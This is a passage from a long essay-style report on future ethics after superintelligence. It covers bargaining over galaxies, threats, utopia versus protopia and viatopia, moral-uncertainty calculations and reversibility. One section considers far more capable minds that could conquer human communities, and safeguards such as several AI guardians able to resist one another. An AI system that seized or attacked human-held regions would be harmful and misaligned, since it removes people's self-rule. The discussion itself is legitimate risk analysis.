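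People who now seem easy to satisfy may also want more once they are rich. Forethought imagines them collecting galaxies, building ever more shrines to themselves or making thousands of blissful copies of themselves. It roughly guesses that altruists would be ten times as common among people who want unlimited resources as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist of the right kind, they would still make up only about one in a hundred of those competing for the distant galaxies. This is a reason to bargain early, while most people would still be content with a small share.

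Some people also care about what others do with their shares. Someone who wants to preserve a few especially beautiful regions could trade for them. But someone who thinks all of space should stay untouched would lose almost everything under the galaxy bargain, since the other two groups would settle all of it. Even giving this person a third of the galaxies would leave two-thirds of space spoiled in their view.

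Someone who regards any suffering as intolerable would see the human galaxy as the worst part of the bargain, even though it would be only one part in 20 billion of the whole. Its people would still grieve and fail, and its wild animals might starve. Trade could remove some of this suffering. Forethought points out that if most people cared little about digital minds, a minority could pay the majority to treat those minds well, provided this was cheap. But supporters of a human-scale utopia may want to keep grief as part of love, so they would be less willing to trade it away.

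A reader of *Stratified Utopia* made a similar objection, arguing that two people cannot compromise if one sees nature as a pit of suffering and the other sees life in a world managed by AI as torture. The essay's writer replied that people with the first view usually care about scale, so they would care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. This is a good answer if these people want to minimise total suffering, but not if they think that no amount is acceptable.

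### Threats

Trade can also give people a reason to make things worse. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world would have been better without her. Dividing the universe could make such threats easier, because nobody could stop Alice in her own region.

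MacAskill gives an example of how much damage people could do by carrying out their threats. Suppose they use 1% of all resources to produce the worst possible things and 99% to produce the best. If good and bad count equally, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, a loss of only two percentage points. If bad things count 100 times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction.

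Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. Laws modeled on those against blackmail and extortion might help, but MacAskill doubts that lawmakers could easily define every threat that matters. For example, a person can legally tell a friend, "I'll be sad if you don't give me money," even if this distresses the friend.

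Forethought says that it has not studied threats in much depth, and that other researchers hesitate to publish on them because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. Its conclusions depend heavily on whether people could prevent destructive threats. If so, trade might bring about a mostly great future on every kind of view Forethought considers except linear ones. Otherwise, even a small number of threats could ruin the future on many of those views.

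### Human communities beside stronger minds

A human community that kept one galaxy, or only one planet, might have neighbours who could destroy it whenever they liked, but its small size would give it some protection. Suppose a single civilisation of far more capable minds holds all the other galaxies and values each equally. It would gain one part in 20 billion by conquering the last one, so the war would be worth fighting only if the chance of losing everything were below one in 20 billion. The humans could deter an attack without being able to win, as long as allies or uncertainty about the outcome kept the risk above that level.

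This protection disappears if the neighbours are small. A civilisation with ten galaxies that valued each equally would increase the value of its holdings by a tenth by taking another, so it would accept up to a 9% chance of losing everything to get it. The early period is also dangerous, because until someone reaches another galaxy, the matter around the Sun is most of what there is to compete for, and minds in a hurry to expand might want it badly.

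*Stratified Utopia* and Forethought suggest several safeguards.

- **Binding contracts.** Forethought thinks superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible, so that the two sides would not have to trust each other. But the humans would have to trust whatever system enforced the contract, and *Stratified Utopia* warns that an agreement made today might not bind minds in the far future.
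- **Strong defences.** It may be much easier to defend a planet or galaxy than to capture one. Nobody knows whether this would hold between opponents of very unequal intelligence, and one reader of the essay expected any real war to leave a single winner in control of everything.
- **Firewalls.** These would stop information from reaching human communities from the stranger parts of the universe. They would prevent greater minds from changing human values by argument, tempting offers or simply making their existence known, and would help people to go on caring about ordinary things.

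Firewalls conflict with the right to leave, since people cannot choose a life they have never heard of. *Stratified Utopia* recognises that this seems unjust, because those inside would have worse lives by most standards and would not know it. It proposes offering people a new life further out when they die, if they would want it on reflection, or copying them so that one version stays and another leaves. Either would help the individual, but the community's way of life would still depend on an arrangement that its members knew nothing about and could not vote to change.

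Without a firewall, a human community could disappear even if nobody attacked it. Its young people could keep leaving for posthuman lives, all by free choice, until the last village was empty. Nozick would not have objected to this, but Cohen would have thought that something valuable had been lost.

Someone would have to maintain all these safeguards, and over millions of years that would probably have to be an AI more capable than the humans it protected. The humans would then be in much the same position as those in Banks's Culture. A human community could reduce the danger by relying on several guardians with different makers, each able to resist the others. Its best chance to insist on this would be before space settlement began, while the stronger minds, or the people building them, still needed human agreement. Forethought warns that if only a few people hold power then, many visions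 of the future may have nobody to bargain for them.

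## Choosing long-term goals under moral uncertainty

Dividing up the future works best for people who know what they want from it. Someone who has weighed the arguments for hedonism, the total view and Cohen's conservatism may not be confident enough in any of them to base her long-term goals on it alone. She still has to decide what to work towards, because governments and companies may make lasting decisions about AI and space long before philosophers agree.

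Someone who is unsure which ideal is right could aim for the one that seems most likely to be right. They could ignore ideals and deal with the worst problems one by one. Or they could try to bring about a society well placed to work out later which futures are best, and then to reach them.

### Aiming at an ideal

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill calls the first strategy utopianism. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave the example of a utilitarian who builds an AI that shares her moral view and hands the world over to it. He thinks utopianism has a bad record even without counting the atrocities. Since Plato's *Republic*, writers have described scores of ideal societies that now look dystopian, and he expects wiser descendants to find any utopia designed today just as abhorrent. This record is strongest as evidence against detailed designs. Few people now want Plato's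 censors, but most would still welcome the peace and plenty that many old utopias promised.

The atrocities are the more serious charge. The philosopher Karl Popper tried to explain them in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) with an argument that has roughly four steps.

1. A plan to rebuild a whole society needs a single final goal.
2. People disagree about final goals, and no scientific test can settle the matter.
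3. The plan takes decades, so its leaders end up silencing people who prefer another goal or complain about the cost.
4. Without complaints, the leaders can't learn that the plan is failing.

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, argued in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988) that someone who believed in a perfect and permanent society could justify any sacrifice to reach it, even though the sacrifice is certain and the society may never arrive. Berlin also thought such a society was impossible in principle, because great goods such as liberty and equality conflict. The Czech novelist Milan Kundera described totalitarianism as a dream of paradise in which some people inevitably get in the way, so the rulers build "a little gulag on the side of Eden".

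Very large futures make Berlin's problem worse. Suppose someone accepts the earlier estimate that biological humans in the Solar System could live 10²⁷ lives, and thinks that killing a million people would raise the chance of that future by one in a billion billion. The expected gain is a billion lives, so on a simple calculation the killing is worthwhile. Nobody could estimate such a tiny probability reliably, which is a good reason to distrust the calculation, but a fanatic might still act on it.

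A 2023 Salon interview applies the warning to today's transhumanists and longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future). The interviewer asks what could be off limits if the goal is a world of astronomical value. Monika Bielskyte, a futures consultant who worked on the film *Black Panther: Wakanda Forever*, objects that disabled and queer people are missing from nearly all utopias and says we have to ask how they disappeared. She also suspects that some technology billionaires talk about settling the cosmos to distract from more ordinary greed. She wants people to design futures with the communities most at risk of harm.

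Her question about who is missing is a useful test for the visions in this report. Karnofsky's first improvement to the world removes diseases, and Bostrom's posthumans have excellent health. Offering a treatment to people who want it doesn't remove anyone, but preventing the birth of everyone with a certain trait does, and short descriptions of utopia rarely make clear which the writer means. Even if her suspicion about billionaires is correct and gives us a reason to distrust them, it doesn't give us a reason to think the futures they describe would be bad.

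Some people who share these worries still defend utopian hopes. *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy* (Hughes, 2026) calls for democratic movements to take control of AI and biotechnology from technology elites and use these technologies to build a post-scarcity world. *Principles for a New Utopianism* (Cave, 2026) argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and proposes a pragmatic utopianism that learns from the twentieth century. *Utopia and the socialist imagination* (McManus, 2026), a review of a book by David Albertson and Jason Blakely, concludes that utopians at their best offer hope without guarantees. Such hope avoids Berlin's first objection, because people who admit that an outcome is uncertain cannot use it to justify certain harm unless they also accept gambles like the one above. But it gives less guidance about what to do.

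### Fixing one problem at a time

Popper proposed "piecemeal engineering", in which reformers find and fight the most urgent evils, because people agree that hunger and torture are bad far more easily than they agree on what perfect happiness is. Small reforms also let people see mistakes and reverse them.

The futurist Kevin Kelly calls a similar idea "protopia". In *Protopia* (2026), he describes a future in which each year is only one or two per cent better than the last. Compounded over a century, 1% a year makes the world 2.7 times better, and 2% makes it seven times better. He expects problems to continue because every invention creates new ones, as ships created shipwrecks. But each round of invention also gives people a few more choices. Three hundred years ago most people could be farmers, or perhaps blacksmiths or bakers, whereas their descendants can be chefs, mathematicians or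 web designers. Kelly rejects utopia because "one person's utopia will become another person's prison" and because he thinks it would soon be boring.

MacAskill compares this approach to a climber who always takes the next step uphill. The climber will reach the top of the nearest hill but will never cross a valley to a higher one. A human-scale utopia could be the lower hill. If posthuman lives were much better but the first people to try them would be lonely and confused, reformers who accepted only immediate improvements would never reach those lives. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the political philosopher Gerald Gaus used the term "the Choice" for the dilemma between a fairly certain local improvement and a distant, uncertain ideal. An advantage of the cautious approach is that it aims at improvements known to be possible.

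MacAskill also objects that a rule to fix the most urgent problems doesn't settle which problems are most urgent, and he expects superintelligence to bring many huge ones at once. Faster AI development, for example, might cure diseases sooner but leave less time to prevent a catastrophe. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that an AI that might soon kill everyone is an urgent problem too. MacAskill replied that such risks are harder to evaluate than visible evils like poverty, and that protopianism gives no way to rank the two.

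### A society that can still choose

MacAskill's alternative is viatopia, a state in which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares it to high ground from which travellers lost in the wilderness can look around. An earlier version, which he developed with Toby Ord, is the "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what the best society would be. Viatopia is broader and need not last long. As MacAskill explains in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), superintelligence could speed up thinking so much that reflection might take little calendar time. He says Nozick's framework of voluntary communities could count as another form of viatopia.

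John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war. He suggests five conditions for a society to be able to steer its future, which it would also need.

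- A wide variety of futures remain possible.
- People are able and willing to reflect on their values.
- Better arguments tend to win public debates over time.
- Ways of making decisions help people get as much as possible of what they value.
- These arrangements are stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

The last condition could conflict with the first, since stability closes off some futures. MacAskill proposes fixing a method and leaving the outcome open. He and Wiblin compare this to the convention that wrote the United States Constitution, which settled procedures under which Americans could keep experimenting with and changing their laws. But the delegates also agreed that Congress could not ban the import of enslaved people before 1808 and that nobody could amend this rule until then, and enslaved people had no say in the decision. Who takes part in such a convention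 may matter as much as how it reaches decisions, and MacAskill lists whether AIs and future generations should have power among the questions that must be answered about a viatopia.

#### Would markets be enough?

A reader called Simon, commenting on MacAskill's essay, suggested that well-run markets might already be enough to produce a good future without anyone having to define it. Governments would prevent monopolies, including a monopoly on superintelligence, and tax activities that harm others.

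Ord replied that the theorems economists cite for this conclusion show less than people think. According to the first, a market without failures reaches a point where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Such a point might still leave one person owning nearly everything while billions stay poor. According to the second, markets can reach the best outcome of this kind, but only after a transfer of wealth that may have to be enormous. Simon agreed that redistribution was essential, but still thought it better to start from existing institutions than from scratch.

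That seems sensible up to a point. But markets respond to people who can pay, so animals, future generations and digital minds without property would count only if someone paid on their behalf. Markets also supply what people want, but the person choosing a long-term goal is unsure what she ought to want.

#### Is it different from protopia?

Simon also asked for cases where viatopia and protopia would lead to different actions, because reformers already work on abundance, science and peace. Kelly's advice to increase options and avoid reducing them makes the two ideas even more similar, as it is very close to MacAskill's first condition for steering.

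MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that someone aiming for viatopia would accept a delay in some of AI's benefits to avoid locking humanity into a bad future. This goal also affects who should control dangerous technology. Many people who worry about extinction want very few actors to control it, which MacAskill considers reasonable but mistaken. He thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views, and that people with total power lose the criticism from equals that improves their ideas. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026) reports his related argument for having several democracies develop superintelligence together. If each of five democracies had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would is about 0.03%. The chances are unlikely to be independent, though, because the same technology could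 undermine all five democracies.

A careful protopian could reach the same conclusions by treating dictatorship and irreversible mistakes as urgent problems. In practice, the views differ mostly in emphasis, and the difference matters most when preventing a distant loss means giving up a visible benefit.

#### Would reflection work?

David Mathers, another reader, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. One answer is that people agree more about means than ends. Parents who disagree about the best career for a child may still agree that the child should learn to read. This answer fits peace and knowledge better than it fits the condition that better arguments win. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI and philosophy, objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that most lack the ability or the philosophical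 tradition to reflect on their values well. He thinks a solution might require a breakthrough in understanding how philosophy works.

MacAskill shares some of this pessimism. He told 80,000 Hours that the most likely failure is that people accept a moral argument but don't act on it, as many already do with arguments for vegetarianism. Religious or political believers might also use technology to keep unwelcome ideas out of their minds. He therefore puts more hope in trade between groups than in everyone agreeing. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter doubted even that, arguing that there is no "we" who could choose a direction together.

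### Two plans and three moral views

A society that tries to keep every option open could still have to choose between a safe plan and an ambitious one. Forethought illustrates this with a table of two plans and three utilitarian views, in which "dystopia" means the worst feasible future. On the first view, value has no limits. On the second, both goodness and badness have limits, and on the third, only goodness does.

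| | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance under the safety-focused plan | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Chance under the upside-focused plan | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Value with no limits | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | −1 |
| Value with limits above and below | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Value with a limit above only | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −10,000 |

A plan's expected value on a given view is the sum of each outcome's probability times its value on that view. With no limits, the safety-focused plan is worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0001, or about 0.05.

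| Moral view | Safety-focused plan | Upside-focused plan |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Limits above and below | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Limit above only | 0.77 | About −999 |

The upside-focused plan is twelve times better on the first view, somewhat worse on the second and a disaster on the third. Someone who gives each view a one in three chance of being right can't simply average these results, because each view's numbers are on its own scale. It would be like averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit.

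The table's figures assume that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Forethought rejects this assumption because astronomers began to appreciate around the 1920s that the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the view with no limits, this made the best feasible future vastly better, but the assumption would still fix its value at 1. Every good of a known size would then shrink to less than a billionth of its former value on that view. The view would almost stop counting in decisions about such goods, and it is hard to see why a bigger universe should make it matter less.

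Another method compares the views in pairs. The first and third views treat bad things the same way, so dystopia should be equally bad on both, which requires multiplying all the first view's figures by 10,000. Common-sense utopia is then worth 1 on the first view, close to its 0.8 on the other two, while the best feasible future is worth 10,000. The second and third views already assign the same values to good futures, so their figures can stay as they are. The next table gives the averages under these two methods and one more. The units differ from row to row, so figures can only be compared within a row.

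| What the views have in common | Safety-focused plan | Upside-focused plan |
|---|---|---|
| The gap from extinction to the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The gap from the worst future to the best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Whatever each pair of views agrees about | 167 | 1,667 |

The safety-focused plan comes out far ahead by the first method, but the upside-focused plan comes out ahead by a factor of ten when the views are compared in pairs. Forethought also considers a statistical method that gives every view the same typical spread of values across possible outcomes, and finds the safety-focused plan slightly ahead. It draws no firm conclusion about which plan is better.

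The ambitious plan scores badly mainly because of its 10% chance of dystopia. If that were instead an extra 10% chance of extinction, the plan would be worth 0.7 on every view and would win even by the first method, by 0.7 to 0.53. But a chance of dystopia of about one in 20,000 would be enough to make it lose by that method. People who disagree about how to compare moral views can therefore agree that the first step in an ambitious plan should be to remove its worst outcomes.

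The example also shows that viatopia is less neutral than it sounds. MacAskill defines it more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. On the view with no limits, a society committed to the upside-focused plan would qualify, with an expected value of 0.6, even though it has a 30% chance of extinction or dystopia. The safer society would not qualify. For people who reject such numbers, he offers a stricter test, which neither plan would pass because it requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one.

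In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) fears that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. The upside-focused plan is this kind of gamble, and it looks attractive on the view that value has no limits. An unwelcome conclusion doesn't prove that utilitarianism is false, since slave owners would have found its conclusions unwelcome too. But a utilitarian who is unsure whether value has limits can't justify the gamble without first defending a way to compare the views.

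### Which choices people can undo

People who don't know which future is best have a reason to prefer choices they can reverse. Staying human for now seems to be one, because a human civilisation could later become posthuman, create digital minds or build hedonium. Turning a galaxy into hedonium would be irreversible, since nothing in it would be capable of wanting a different future.

Even someone who values scale would lose little by waiting. Ord estimates that the expansion of space removes about one part in five billion of the reachable universe each year. A thousand-year delay would lose about one part in five million, so it would be worthwhile if it raised the expected value of the future by more than 0.00002%. This calculation leaves out the risk of catastrophe during the wait, which could easily be larger than the loss from expansion.

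The delay matters far more to people alive today. About 60 million people die each year, and better technology might have given some of them centuries of healthy life. Someone with a person-affecting view will care more about them than about distant galaxies. But many of these benefits don't require an irreversible decision like replacing humanity, which would close off nearly every other future. Doctors could treat ageing without committing humanity to anything else.

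Staying human doesn't by itself keep options open either. Settlers could divide up space while everyone was still biological, and Forethought warns that the first generation able to fix its values permanently might do so before thinking them through. The opposite danger is that values drift until they are worthless. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests ways to avoid early commitments, such as preventing a dictatorship based on advanced AI, delaying decisions about who governs space, making new global institutions explicitly temporary and slowing the explosive growth of AI capabilities. Temporary institutions protect people only if those who run them don't control the decision to renew them.

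Tristan Katz, commenting on MacAskill's essay, thought that delaying superintelligence until it is safe should come before any positive vision, and that describing a good outcome might make people forget the danger. Another reader replied that people find it easier to act on a vision of what they want than on a warning. The two views are compatible if the vision includes the delay, and a slower transition would also give people more time to choose long-term goals.

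A reader of Forethought's newsletter went further and suggested "viatopia all the way down", in which society never gives a final answer and stays open to improvement. This would protect people from accepting a future that only seemed excellent. But an option is valuable because someone might use it, and a civilisation that kept waiting to settle a distant galaxy, in case it found a better use for it, would eventually lose the chance.

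### Keeping humanity as it is for good

Some people don't want to leave long-term goals open. Moorhouse calls their position a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must carry on recognisably human values. To them, a future run by AI successors would seem empty even if the successors reflected carefully and did nothing that humans found offensive. Moorhouse contrasts this view with Faggella's hope for a worthy successor, on which a great future must be radically different from the present. Both sides want to prevent an AI catastrophe, so they can cooperate for now, but they disagree deeply about what should happen next.

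Supporters of "humanity forever" have reason to distrust a plan that only postpones the decision. Suppose that each century there is a 1% chance that humanity chooses to become something else and can't change back. The chance that it would still be human is about 37% after 10,000 years and about one in 23,000 after 100,000 years. Anyone who wants human life to last will therefore want a permanent rule. Agar's argument about later selves also supports such a rule, since we could hardly rely on descendants who had come to care less about being human to protect human life.

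A permanent rule would be as hard to undo as the changes it forbids. The people who made it would be deciding for others who might live millions of years later, know far more, and suffer from limits they could easily remove. Enforcing the rule for all that time against every group that wanted to change would also take the kind of unchallengeable power that Popper feared. Supporters can reply that every generation makes some choices for the next, and that allowing humanity to disappear would constrain the future just as much.

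A narrower rule that guarantees human communities always have somewhere to live, without forbidding anyone else to change, would take less power to enforce. It would satisfy people who want human life to continue, but not those who think the whole future should stay human. Like other safeguards for human communities, it would have to be in place early, so someone still unsure about "humanity forever" has a reason to support it now and leave the wider question for later.
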